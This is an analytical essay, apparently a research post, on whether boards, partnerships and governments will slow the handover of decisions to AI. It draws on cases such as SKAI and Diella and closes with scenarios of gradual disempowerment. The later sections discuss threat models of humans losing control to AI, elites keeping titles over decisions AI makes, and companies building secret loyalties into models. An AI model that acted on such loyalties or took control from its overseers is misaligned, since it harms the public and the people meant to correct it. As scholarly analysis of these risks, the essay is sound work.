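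Executives' attitudes seem to matter more than the job-loss video. Managers who thought their company's leaders supported AI scored 0.84 standard deviations higher on adoption plans than those who saw little support, about twice the video's effect. On average, managers with supportive leaders who had just watched the job-loss video were still more willing to adopt AI than managers with unsupportive leaders who had watched the neutral one. This suggests that middle managers would struggle to resist a chief executive determined to adopt AI, but it doesn't prove it, because companies whose leaders support AI may differ in other ways.

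Merritt and colleagues measured managers' intentions minutes after the video, and some of the staffing questions were about what managers would do if they had the authority. Nobody checked whether any of them later turned down a system. The managers also came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its members tend to be more comfortable with technology than other people. Only 6% of the American managers and 3% of the British ones were executives, about 85 people across three videos, which is too few to draw useful conclusions about executives alone.

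### The missing experiment on elites

A limited search, mostly for studies of executives, found no experiment in which sitting directors, legislators, senior civil servants or military officers chose whether to hand their own decisions to AI. Such experiments may well exist, especially on officials and officers, whom the search barely covered. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) reviews research available up to late September 2026. Its evidence comes from laboratory tasks and particular occupations, and it extends that evidence to executives by theoretical argument.

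Studies of ordinary people cannot easily replace experiments on the people who must approve a technology, because people may dislike delegating for reasons unrelated to power. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of research on AI and cooperation, describes an experiment in which players let artificial agents act for them in a group game. Afterwards, most of the players, none of whom had a post to protect, said they would prefer to play the game themselves, perhaps because the winnings had been very unequal. A director might likewise reject an AI system because she dislikes delegating or doubts that the system works.

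Researchers could isolate self-interest by asking several hundred directors, partners and senior officials to approve or reject an AI system for a familiar decision, such as which loans a bank should make. Everyone would see the same evidence on cost and accuracy. The only difference, set at random, would be whether the system took over a decision the participant makes herself or one her subordinates make. If the brake hypothesis is right, people should reject the system more often when the decision is their own. About 170 people in each group would be enough to reliably detect a fall in approval from 50% to 35%.

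The same study could test what people who refuse are trying to protect. Some participants who stand to lose their own decisions to the system would be told that they would keep their title, salary and right to sign. If most of them then approved the system, companies could overcome resistance by preserving these benefits, without leaving anyone in control. Others would be told that their main competitors had already adopted the system and cut costs by 2%, 20% or 50%. Comparing their answers would show how large an advantage it takes to overcome resistance.

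Retired directors would make a useful comparison because they understand the work but have no post to lose. If they refused approval as often as sitting directors, doubts about the technology or a habit of making decisions would be a better explanation than self-interest. Age would complicate the comparison, since older people may be warier of AI for other reasons.

Managers lose nothing by approving an imaginary system, so the best version of this experiment would take place inside a company about to introduce a real one. The company could offer its division heads different terms at random, such as a bonus, a guaranteed future role or neither. Researchers would then follow the decisions for at least a year, because a division head can approve a system and keep making decisions as before. They would need a strict measure of use, like the 1,000-ball threshold in Sialkot, perhaps the share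 of the system's decisions that took effect unchanged.

Such an experiment would be harder to arrange with company boards or ministers. A company has only one board, and a minister is unlikely to let researchers decide at random what powers she gives up. Those who agreed would probably be the least worried about losing control, so the experiment would tend to underestimate resistance.

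## Boards, partnerships and governments since 2025

Company boards are already deciding how far to use AI in their own work. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and a few well-publicised cases. It needs some caution, because companies that sell software or advice to boards carried out several of the surveys.

### What directors report

Board Intelligence, which sells board software, surveyed 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and chief financial officers in Britain, the United States, the Nordic countries and the Middle East. In the main results, published in June, some 84% said their boards had discussed which decisions people should lead and which AI should lead (Pantelides, 2026, *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*). According to Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, 49% said their board was actively reviewing which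 decisions people should keep making as AI improves.

A review could lead a board to reserve acquisitions for people, or to conclude that AI can set most of the company's prices. The 49% would therefore support the brake hypothesis only if many of these boards ended up keeping decisions that AI could make well. The respondents also don't seem very worried about their own roles. They expected AI to reshape their companies, but 40% thought boards would change little or not at all over the next five years.

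Surveys disagree about how much directors use AI. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) found that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months, and that 60% of these users sat on boards with no formal AI policy. OnBoard sells board software, so it benefits if boards worry about unsupervised AI. *How boards are using AI today* (Cooper and Morrison, 2026) surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies for the accounting firm Deloitte. Nearly half of the public companies had not formally enabled AI for board work, and most respondents were unsure whether their directors used it.

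Both results can be right if directors use AI without telling the company. Ferreira and Li assume that chief executives do the same, and that boards cannot forbid this private use. A board's official caution is therefore poor evidence of how much its members rely on the software. Cooper and Morrison found mostly modest uses, such as summarising reports and preparing questions. But a director who reads only the summary depends on the software to include what she needs to know.

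Some chief executives seem to worry that boards are too keen on AI. In *Split Decisions* (2026), a survey of 625 chief executives and directors by the consultancy BCG, more than a third of the chief executives thought boards overestimated AI's ability to replace human capabilities. Directors also have a practical reason to go slowly. IESE Insight's *More than half of boards of directors have yet to see significant...* reports that 55% of board members surveyed in 24 countries did not think AI was yielding significant value yet.

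In *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), Ryan McManus attributes some of this slowness to "a cautious approach or even self-protection", but does not estimate how much. He heads the New York chapter of the National Association of Corporate Directors and runs a business that advises boards on AI. He warns people who are protecting themselves that their competitors won't wait.

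### The agent at Lloyds

In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100 index of the largest companies listed in London to acknowledge using an AI agent in its boardroom. Retail Banker International reports that directors and senior executives use it to review confidential material, prepare for meetings and check their decisions for bias. The agent advises the board but has no seat or vote. Lloyds says it is "trialling" the tools.

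Board Intelligence, which produced the 49% figure, also supplied the agent, so it sells a product that a board might buy after such a review. Its chief executive, Pippa Begg, expects that a later version could interrupt directors in a meeting to disagree with them, but she calls giving AI a formal vote a "dangerous leap".

An AI system can gain real authority over a board's decisions without a vote to grant it. Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers around 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that some boards have reportedly used AI to break a stalemate, which is normally the chair's job. If eight directors are evenly split over buying a company and all agree to accept the software's answer, the software decides the purchase, even though the chair keeps her title. McEnteggart's account is second-hand, and nobody seems to have counted how often this happens.

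Fear of blame could push boards the same way. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) suggests that directors may find it harder to justify overlooking a risk that an AI tool could have identified. Following the software would protect them from blame, as it protected the bail judges. Jørgensen works for Board Intelligence, which would benefit if directors felt obliged to use such tools.

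### Why directors have to be human

In most countries a director must be a human being rather than a company, according to *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026). Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, requires this of every director. Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires only that each company have at least one human director. In principle, another company could therefore hold a second seat and let software make its decisions, although it would need a human director of its own.

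The rule ensures that somebody can be held responsible. A court can order a director to pay damages or ban her from running companies, but an AI system has no money or career to lose. Bana and Julka explain that directors cannot delegate their duties either. Directors may use AI to analyse an acquisition, but they must make the decision themselves, and a machine's recommendation does not excuse negligence. Some legal scholars want boards to treat AI output like advice from an outside expert. Directors could then usually follow it, provided they chose the system carefully and questioned its output.

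Legislators mostly wrote these rules before anyone proposed an AI director, so the rules are not evidence that elites are resisting AI. They may still slow the handover of control, because changing them takes a new law in each country. But they do more to keep humans on boards than to ensure that those humans use their own judgement. A court can easily establish that eight people voted, but it would be much harder to show that they simply did what the software recommended.

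### SKAI

Kazakhstan's government, the only shareholder of the state fund Samruk-Kazyna, elected an AI system called SKAI to the fund's board on 26 September 2025. The fund controls the national railway and large oil, uranium and electricity companies, and Smolina (2026), in *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund*, describes it as the country's largest state-owned holding company. The fund announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that SKAI had voting rights and analysed material including the board's decisions since 2008.

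Kazakh law on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to sit on a board. The Samruk-Kazyna fund defended the appointment of SKAI, an AI system, to its board by telling an association of minority shareholders that the government elects the fund's directors under a separate law. Ospanov (2025) replies in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* that a rule about who elects directors does not determine who is eligible. Birchall reports that the country's financial regulator also considers the appointment a breach of national law. SKAI has stayed on the board as a pilot.

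The rule has had little effect because few people can enforce it in court. Ospanov explains that only a shareholder, or a director who missed the meeting or voted against the decision, can challenge a board decision. The sole shareholder appointed SKAI, and the prime minister chairs the board. Ospanov advises investors to ask for written promises of compensation in case a court cancels a decision that SKAI took part in. If enough investors did so, an AI director would become expensive, which might discourage a government more than the regulator has.

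SKAI's formal authority is one vote of eight when the board is full. Until 20 December 2025 the board had only six human members, so SKAI could have broken a three-three tie. The fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting, and Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* records that it took part in six of the seven meetings held in 2025 after its election. We can't tell from attendance whether its vote ever changed a decision.

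It is also unclear who controls SKAI's vote. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee ballot, without convening. Somebody has to give SKAI the papers and may have to sign its ballot, and Ospanov notes that this might count as delegating a director's work, which Kazakh law forbids. SKAI runs on the fund's premises, so its operators presumably answer to the managers the board is supposed to supervise.

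The fund originally told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. It now lists SKAI as a board member but counts only the four human outsiders as independent (Samruk-Kazyna, *Board of Directors*).

None of those four lost a seat. A presidential aide had left the board the day before SKAI joined, but another aide took a seat in December. The case therefore doesn't show whether directors would accept being replaced, but it does show that they could not, or did not care to, keep an AI system off the board once the owner wanted it there.

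Their position has since weakened. In November 2026 investigators detained the fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. On 1 December the government appointed a successor, and President Tokayev criticised the fund's boards as ineffective and called on the fund to lead in adopting advanced technology (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*). The fund had promoted SKAI as a way to improve transparency, although an AI director can examine only the information its operators give it.

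### How partners are paid

Partners in law, audit and consulting firms have a stronger veto than Samruk-Kazyna's directors, because they usually own the business. They split its profit each year, by seniority or by how much business each brings in, and they vote on who runs the firm and on large matters such as mergers. A retiring partner typically gets back the capital she put in, but she cannot sell her share of future profits.

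Older partners have a reason to oppose anything that costs money now and pays off later. Suppose an AI system would cost a firm with 100 partners £20m this year and add £5m to profit in every later year. Each partner would give up £200,000 and then gain £50,000 a year, so anyone who would collect fewer than four years of gains would lose money. Firms can avoid much of this problem by renting software, which spreads the cost over the years they use it.

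Hourly billing may be a bigger obstacle. Suppose a law firm charges clients £300 an hour for a junior lawyer who costs it £100 an hour, and AI cuts a ten-hour job to four hours. Leaving aside the price of the software, the firm's profit on the job would be:

| Billing | Client pays | Junior's time costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, without AI | £3,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Hourly, with AI | £1,200 | £400 | £800 |
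| Fixed fee, without AI | £3,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| Fixed fee, with AI | £3,000 | £400 | £2,600 |

With hourly billing, using AI on this job costs the firm £1,200, so partners might delay using it even if no machine could do their own work. The loss disappears if the firm can sell the six spare hours to another client. Clients also influence the decision, because one who learns that the job takes four hours will not pay for ten, and may start doing it in-house.

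Partners have a financial reason to use AI for junior work. Much of their income is the margin on juniors' time, and with fixed fees they can keep that margin while paying fewer salaries. Business Insider reported in 2025 that PwC planned to cut its entry-level hiring in the United States by about a third over three years, partly because of AI. Here, partners' short horizons speed up the handover to AI, because a firm that trains too few juniors will run out of future partners only in ten or fifteen years, when many of the people who voted for the cuts will have retired.

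The larger firms took up AI early. Allen & Overy, a London law firm, had given 3,500 lawyers access to the legal AI system Harvey by early 2023. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, found that 26% of legal organisations were using generative AI in 2025, up from 14% a year before. At the start of 2026 Bob Sternfels, the head of McKinsey, said the consultancy had at least 20,000 AI agents alongside about 40,000 employees. Partners could use all these systems without giving up any of their own decisions. In Britain, for instance, a named individual still has to sign a company's audit report on the audit firm's behalf.

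Outside investors could take away the partners' veto. Auditing rules generally require accountants to control any firm that signs audits, so investors have split firms in two. The accountants keep the audit practice, and the investors buy into a separate company that does the tax and advisory work. New Mountain Capital, a private equity firm, bought a majority of Grant Thornton's American business in this way in 2024. Investors care about profits many years ahead because those profits affect the price at which they can sell their stake. The partners receive money at once, as members of the London and New York exchanges did. Most American states still bar outsiders from owning law firms, but the accounting firm KPMG obtained a licence to practise law in Arizona in February 2025.

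### Albania and the Emirates

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement. He said that Diella would gradually take over decisions on government contracts and that tenders would become free of corruption. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional.

Diella's formal authority is much smaller than its title implies. The president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so he answers for whatever it does. If Diella came to choose the winning bids, some real authority would pass to AKSHI, the state agency that built it with Microsoft. In December 2025, Albanian prosecutors had the agency's director and her deputy placed under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. If the allegations are true, the people who ran the software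 had much the same temptations as the officials whose decisions Diella was supposed to take over.

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an office that would use AI to help draft laws, track their effects and propose amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. That June the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state companies. Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company had already added an AI system, Aiden Insight, to its board as a non-voting observer in 2024, according to Bana and Julka.

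An advisory member cannot outvote a minister, and the rulers of the Emirates still approve its laws. But as in Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority over a long bill may lie with whoever drafted it. Fewer people could object to a draft in the Emirates than in most countries, because its parliament is only advisory.

In Kazakhstan, Albania and the Emirates, leaders introduced AI systems without giving up any of their own posts. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument that rulers may prefer AI to officials who can build their own power bases. But all three governments also wanted publicity for their technology, and a government that quietly decided against an AI minister would not have made the news.

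### Whose posts they protect

Far more business leaders expect AI to reduce the number of lower-level managers than the number of top executives. *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says* (Sugue, 2026) describes a survey of 775 leaders by the Conference Board, a business research group. Only 4% expected fewer top executive roles, while 38% expected fewer middle managers and 36% expected fewer front-line managers and project leaders.

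These answers fit the idea that elites resist only the automation of their own posts, but they are forecasts rather than refusals to automate. Someone with no post to protect might make the same forecast, because a company has few top executives to begin with and somebody has to answer to its shareholders and the courts. Asking middle managers and executives separately would help test the idea, because self-interest should lead each group to expect the cuts to fall on the other.

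Executives have pressed their staff to use AI. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of Shopify, told employees to show why AI could not do a job before they asked to hire anyone. In August 2025 Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had dismissed engineers who had no good reason for not trying AI coding tools. Both men founded the companies they run, so they may be more forceful than most executives. But their orders would outweigh the reluctance that Merritt and colleagues produced in managers with a two-minute video.

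Some executives would also replace their directors with AI. Brian Stafford, the head of the board software company Diligent, told Birchall about a chief executive who said he would "immediately replace a couple of my board members with AI". The chief executive asked whether the software could cost half as much as a director, and said he wanted to make his directors nervous. He was half joking, and Stafford has a product to sell. But directors can dismiss a chief executive, so he had a reason besides cost to want them replaced.

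A few leaders talk about automating their own jobs. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in November 2025 that it would be shameful if his company were not the first big one with an AI chief executive. Altman is still chief executive, and the remark helps promote the AI that OpenAI sells.

Self-protection alone doesn't explain these cases. An elite of this kind slows the handover of its own decisions to AI systems but speeds it up for everyone else's. The chief executive who wanted cheaper directors, the partners who need fewer juniors and the prime minister with a virtual procurement minister all stood to gain by automating the work of people who cost them money or could obstruct them.

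### The founders of AI companies

Founders of AI companies have the least reason to slow the spread of AI, and some answer to almost nobody. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes the papers that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, filed that month to sell shares to the public. A trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock. A single share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so they can outvote all other shareholders combined on those matters.

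Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing this vote. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

Directors of banks and pension funds therefore cannot use their shares to slow Anthropic down, however well connected they are. They can refuse to buy its products, but their competitors can still buy them.

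The same voting control would protect founders who wanted to go slower, but it would not stop customers from leaving a company that slowed down alone. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing for a slowdown in AI, and Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed the idea, as McManus recounts.

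## What the evidence implies for forecasts of gradual disempowerment

Founders who can outvote their shareholders still need customers, and governments that adopt AI slowly still have to compete with those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues expect this competition to wear down anyone who refuses to delegate to AI. Some critics doubt this because they expect frightened people to organise against AI. Others think the people at the top will keep control of AI and only the rest of the population will lose influence.

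### Resistance, and the people at the top

Jedlička stresses that people react to what they expect AI to do as well as to what it has done. One of his examples is the bank run, in which depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A forecast about AI can instead defeat itself if it alarms enough people into preventing what it describes. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect the technology. This could happen before AI has the abilities that people fear.

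He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party can hold back uses that threaten stability, and the United States has relied mostly on voluntary measures. A brake could therefore work in some countries but not others, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of influence.

Jedlička has found a real gap in the forecast, but we can't tell from his argument how large it is. He grants that he has not specified under what conditions each of his mechanisms would decide the outcome, and he points out that a government that suppresses a revolt may entrench the existing order for decades. Kulveit and colleagues think AI surveillance could let a state predict unrest and stop it early. This answer works better against crowds, which police can disperse, than against insiders. If a medical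 regulator refuses to license an AI system, somebody has to change the law or replace her.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that those in charge would. Much of its argument assumes that AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what the people it serves want. Wages may disappear, but the owners of capital would still collect the income that AI produces, and officials would still hold their offices. Both groups could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. It estimates that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though this is a very rough guess made after a couple of days' thought.

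The critic also thinks that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good for people, and compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. A patient whose illness an AI system diagnoses correctly has gained some control over her life, even if her doctor has lost some over his work. A doctor protecting his post has as much reason to block an excellent system as a dangerous one, so a strong brake based on self-interest could deprive the public of large benefits.

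Kulveit replied in the post's comments that the answer depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI systems serve the state as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may approve whatever the systems produce. If the systems serve the president personally, a republic turns into a personal dictatorship, which Kulveit expects both the state and its citizens to fight. The critic then asked why officials would not see the danger coming and change the systems' goals. One possible reason, based on Aghion and Tirole's model, is that people with a capable adviser have less and less reason to check its work. An adviser that warned them without being asked would solve much of this problem, so the disagreement is partly about whether anyone will build and buy such advisers.

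### Why elites might still give way

Most of the ties that the brake hypothesis relies on work within one country. American doctors can lobby Congress, but they have no say over whether China's army or factories use AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that countries that rely on people for defence, economic development or regulation may fall behind those that give more power to AI. They also argue that moving first brings advantages in military uses, economic planning and diplomacy.

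The critic replies that only a few states and companies lead in AI, and that their leaders deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. This depends on whether the others can catch up with the first to delegate. Suppose two governments agree not to delegate control to AI. Each gains 3 a year while both hold back and 1 a year once both delegate. A government that breaks the agreement gains 5 in the first year, and then the other delegates too. Over ten years, holding back yields 30 and breaking the agreement yields 5 + (9 × 1) = 14, so both have good reason to hold back. But if the first to delegate gains a lead that the other can never close, it gains 5 every year, or 50 in total. Leaders who expect such a lead therefore have little reason to cooperate, even if there are only a few of them.

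They also need to know whether the other side is cheating. The critic raises this problem in the same post while trying to make the best case for the forecast. One country's AI must inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it will keep a promise, and the second country may refuse for fear of revealing secrets. One of Kulveit's co-authors added in the comments that cooperation also requires the parties to divide the gains, and no division is clearly the right one.

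Within a country, the people who slow delegation to AI can also give a ruler a reason to delegate. The more often officials or soldiers refuse orders, the more the ruler gains from AI systems that obey. Their refusal can block a decision only while their superiors cannot easily replace them, and AI makes replacing them easier.

Rulers could also use AI profits to buy elites' consent. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil-dependent states, where the government can distribute wealth to keep the army and social elites loyal. Elites' small numbers make it easier for them to organise, but also make them cheaper to buy off. In a hypothetical country that produces $3 trillion a year, paying 20,000 senior people $1 million each would cost $20 billion, or about 0.7% of output.

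The recipients would have to trust that the payments will continue once they can no longer obstruct anything. Acemoglu and Robinson identified the same problem for landlords facing industrialisation. But some people may not mind losing power eventually. The same co-author imagines people agreeing to be rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI takes over. Each person who accepts such a deal puts pressure on the others, who need power now to have any later.

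Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that laws requiring human oversight would help much. He expects overseers who argue with an AI system or slow it down to lose their jobs, and many people to agree to act as its "sock puppet". He also thinks that anyone who doubts countries can agree to pause AI development should be even more doubtful about limiting its use, since that involves every firm and person who might benefit. The former Cigna doctor's account of being told by her managers to work faster fits his prediction about overseers. Virginia's judges are a counterexample, since they ignored most of the recommendations to divert offenders and kept their posts. His prediction is probably most accurate where the person who profits from delegation also employs the overseer.

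### How fast a protected sector could shrink

A forecast needs a speed as well as a direction. Suppose AI-run rivals take a fixed fraction r of a protected sector's remaining business each year. After t years the sector keeps (1 − r)^t of what it had, and half is gone after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r) years. The rates below are invented for illustration:

| Remaining business lost each year | Half is gone after | Nine-tenths is gone after |
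|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34.3 years | 114 years |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 21.9 years |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 6.5 years |

If the annual rate of loss, r, were 2%, most of today's partners and directors would retire before half the business had gone. If it were 30%, the legal profession would lose about two-thirds of its work in the time it takes to complete a three-year law degree. People who expect interlocking elites to slow delegation to AI and people who forecast gradual disempowerment may agree that r is above zero and disagree only about its size.

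The rate is unlikely to stay constant. The London trading floor's share of Bund futures shrank by about 4% a year between 1993 and January 1997, then by at least 30% a month from December 1997 to July 1998. Improvements in AI could also raise the rate. If the rate starts at 5% a year and doubles every year, it takes between three and four years to lose half the business, compared with 13.5 years at a constant 5%.

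Forecasts of gradual disempowerment depend heavily on how large an advantage AI-run firms have, and licensing rules can shrink that advantage. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) compares American laws and bills that keep a person involved in automated decisions. A 2025 Virginia law requires only some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. A 2026 California bill would require employers to gather their own evidence about a worker before acting on an algorithm's recommendation. An Illinois bill would bar AI entirely from certain nursing tasks, such as assessments and decisions to discharge a patient.

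These differences could matter more than whether a law exists. Suppose a professional who costs $60 an hour needs 30 minutes for a job, and an AI system does it for $1. If the law requires only a one-minute check by a professional, the AI-run firm pays $2 and its traditional rival pays $30. If the law requires 20 minutes of independent investigation, the AI-run firm pays $21, a saving of 30%. If the law reserves the whole job for professionals, the AI-run firm loses its cost advantage, unless customers can buy the service elsewhere.

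Some services are easier to buy from abroad than others. A company can send a contract abroad for review, but a hospital cannot send a patient abroad every time a nurse has to assess him. In L Rudolf L's *A history of the future, 2025-2040*, a fictional scenario from 2025, many AI-run companies move to less regulated places in the early 2030s and serve their customers from there. Governments can try to block such services, as European states once blocked cheap ribbons. Blocking a service delivered over the internet would be harder, and a government that fears falling behind may not want to try.

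Liability can speed up or slow delegation, depending on who pays for mistakes. A hospital that must compensate patients for its software's errors has a reason to go slowly. If the blame falls on the nurse who approved the software's advice, the hospital can delegate more cheaply. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a worker's position in such cases a "moral crumple zone". Another California bill that Khan describes would protect health workers from liability when an AI system causes harm. The bill might shift the cost to hospitals or software companies and make them more careful, but it would also give workers less reason to object.

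### Lasting delay

If r stays close to zero for decades, the brake has worked in the simplest sense. That outcome is most likely where the work is local, the government enforces the rules and customers accept the cost.

A lasting delay could protect the public as well as the insiders, because companies and governments that still need people's work have to take some account of what those people want. But the delay would have to cover a large part of the workforce. If directors and surgeons keep their jobs while AI replaces clerks, drivers and junior lawyers, the public still loses most of its bargaining power.

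A country that holds back alone may also lose influence abroad. In L Rudolf L's scenario, India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban AI and robots and stop almost all foreign trade. The European Union slows the spread of AI through regulation and becomes irrelevant in world politics. The scenario is fictional, but it illustrates Kulveit and colleagues' concern that the most powerful economies might end up being those whose citizens have the least say. People in the slower countries would keep their influence over their own governments but have little influence over other countries' governments.

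Delay is more useful if people spend it looking for solutions. The critique *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that a slow loss of control lets people study the problem as it appears and respond with the help of better AI. Kulveit and colleagues likewise think that temporary limits could lead to more robust solutions. But self-interested professionals have no particular reason to look for those solutions, because the delay already gives them what they want.

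### Delay, then collapse

In an invented example, one sector loses 10% of its remaining business every year and has 35% left after ten years. A second sector loses nothing for ten years because a law protects it, then loses 30% a year after the law changes. By year 15 the second sector has 17% left, less than the first sector's 21%, although an observer in year nine would have thought the second sector much safer.

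A legislature could set off the collapse by withdrawing protection, as the Texas legislature did when lawyers there tried to ban a program for writing wills. A military rival's success with AI could also set it off, as could a large group of customers leaving together because each expects the others to leave.

In this outcome, people who retire in time keep their influence and income. Younger colleagues may do worse than they would have without protection, because they will have spent years training for posts that then disappear. The public also gets less practice living with AI in that sector before depending on it heavily.

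A sudden break could also halt delegation to AI. Jedlička thinks events might follow the gradual forecasts for a long time, until unrest or revolution interrupts them, seemingly without warning. Years of smooth delegation would then be as misleading a guide to what comes next as years of successful resistance.

### Human titles over AI decisions

L Rudolf L's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* describes in detail elites and ordinary office workers who keep their posts without making the decisions. In the scenario, American Democrats propose laws before the 2028 election that would keep humans "in the loop" in many company and government functions. Opponents object that people will collect salaries for approving whatever AI produces. Some supporters reply that this is the purpose, because it gives people an income while the country cannot yet afford to pay everyone directly. The Republicans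 win the election, but the European Union passes a milder version of the laws.

By the end of the 2020s in this story, many office workers spend a few hours holding meetings and approving decisions that require their approval by law or contract. Companies admit off the record that humans are not really in the loop. Competition from fully automated firms and foreign rivals then puts pressure on companies to drop even these formal roles.

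Another law in the scenario, passed in 2033, requires companies to sell household robot services through local licence holders. The holders do little, since robots do the plumbing and AI handles the planning and accounts. Well-connected families try to capture the licences and keep newcomers out. Blocking competition protects their income but preserves no human control over the work. By 2040 AI does the executives' jobs too, and the people who own everything on paper watch their wealth grow without understanding what the machines are doing.

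The scenario is fiction, but current legislation allows its first steps. Khan reports that some bills would excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person had reviewed the result in any way. An earlier version of a California bill on critical infrastructure would have banned performance targets that push workers to accept the software's recommendations. A similar ban in health insurance would address the pressure that the former Cigna doctor described. The later version keeps the workers' right to override the software but drops the ban.

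The value of a formal title depends on whether its holder can take back decisions delegated to AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have lost both their influence and any realistic way to regain it. Suppose an insurer's board has the right to switch off its pricing software. If the company still employs people who can set prices, the board can take the work back, but if those people left years ago, the right is nearly useless. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes how this can happen to a government, as delegation weakens people's abilities until they can no longer contest the systems' decisions.

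Kulveit's example of a title without power is the British monarch. Officials still collect customs duties in the monarch's name, but the monarch no longer controls them. A commenter on the post objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and his son James II was deposed. On this view, directors and ministers would also notice that they were losing power and fight to keep it. The history supports the commenter on how the monarchy declined, but an office-holder who gets good advice from an AI and keeps her salary and rank has less provocation to fight than Charles I had.

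This outcome protects the income and status of office-holders, and of many other people if enough jobs legally require a human, but it leaves all of them without influence over the decisions they sign.

### Insiders who control the AI

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview recorded in December 2025 that AI could concentrate power in very few hands without a coup. At present, anyone who wants to run Amazon or invade a country needs many people to cooperate, and they can refuse if the plan is bad enough. A small group with a large AI workforce would not need their cooperation.

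Hadshar imagines a future in which the United States still holds elections. Small groups within the parties choose the candidates, increasingly using biased AI systems run by large technology companies, so the candidates approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, and candidates compete by offering better payments from the state. Voters go along with this because they are getting richer. A few people decide foreign policy and investment and influence what the public believes.

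Elites who protect their own power could help bring about gradual disempowerment. Executives who refuse to hand over their own decisions but replace the staff below them with AI have fewer people who can say no to them. The brake hypothesis would be correct about these executives, who would keep their power, but the public would be no better off than if AI made the decisions.

Most of today's elites would probably not belong to the small group either. Hadshar accepts that almost everyone would lose from such an outcome, including some current elites and people at AI companies that fall behind. A bank director or a senior surgeon therefore has a reason to oppose it. She also thinks that narrower groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, may be more important checks than the public. Elites could be most useful as a brake in this case, because one elite would be restraining another.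 The restraining elites would need sources of information that the leading group did not control, and Hadshar favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems.

Some precautions might only change who ends up with power. For example, outside auditors could check AI models for secret loyalties to the company that built them, which would make it harder for the company to seize power. But the audits would also remove a possible protection against government misuse, because the company might have used such a loyalty to disable its systems if a government misused them.

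Extreme concentration of power could also last longer than past dictatorships. Nazi Germany fell to rival states, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with them. A single dominant power would have no such rivals. Several powers might instead use AI to enforce a permanent agreement about who controls what, although nobody knows whether this will be technically possible. In L Rudolf L's scenario, America's elite begins to feel in the late 2030s that it no longer depends on the public. Governments then treat spending on people rather like foreign aid and struggle to devote more than 1% of their resources to it.

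This outcome protects at most a few people from disempowerment, perhaps only temporarily. In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit argued that the person nominally in charge of a state or large company is often closer to its servant than its master. If he is right, the last insiders could gradually become office-holders who sign what AI decides. The critic finds this hard to believe of presidents and heads of AI companies, because they would want truthful advisers and could afford them.

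### Telling the outcomes apart

Counting how many directors, doctors and officials still have their posts would not tell us which outcome is coming, because all four could begin with the same people in the same offices. Other signs would be more informative:

| Outcome | Signs that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Lasting delay | Professionals still do the protected work themselves where AI is clearly better, and governments successfully block unlicensed services from abroad |
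| Delay, then collapse | Large customers test AI-run rivals, fewer people train for the profession, and insiders sell their stakes early |
| Human titles over AI decisions | Time per decision falls, reviewers miss obvious errors, and organisations cannot work with the system switched off |
| Insiders who control the AI | Leaders can still overrule the AI, but few employees can refuse the leaders, and election results stop affecting major policies |

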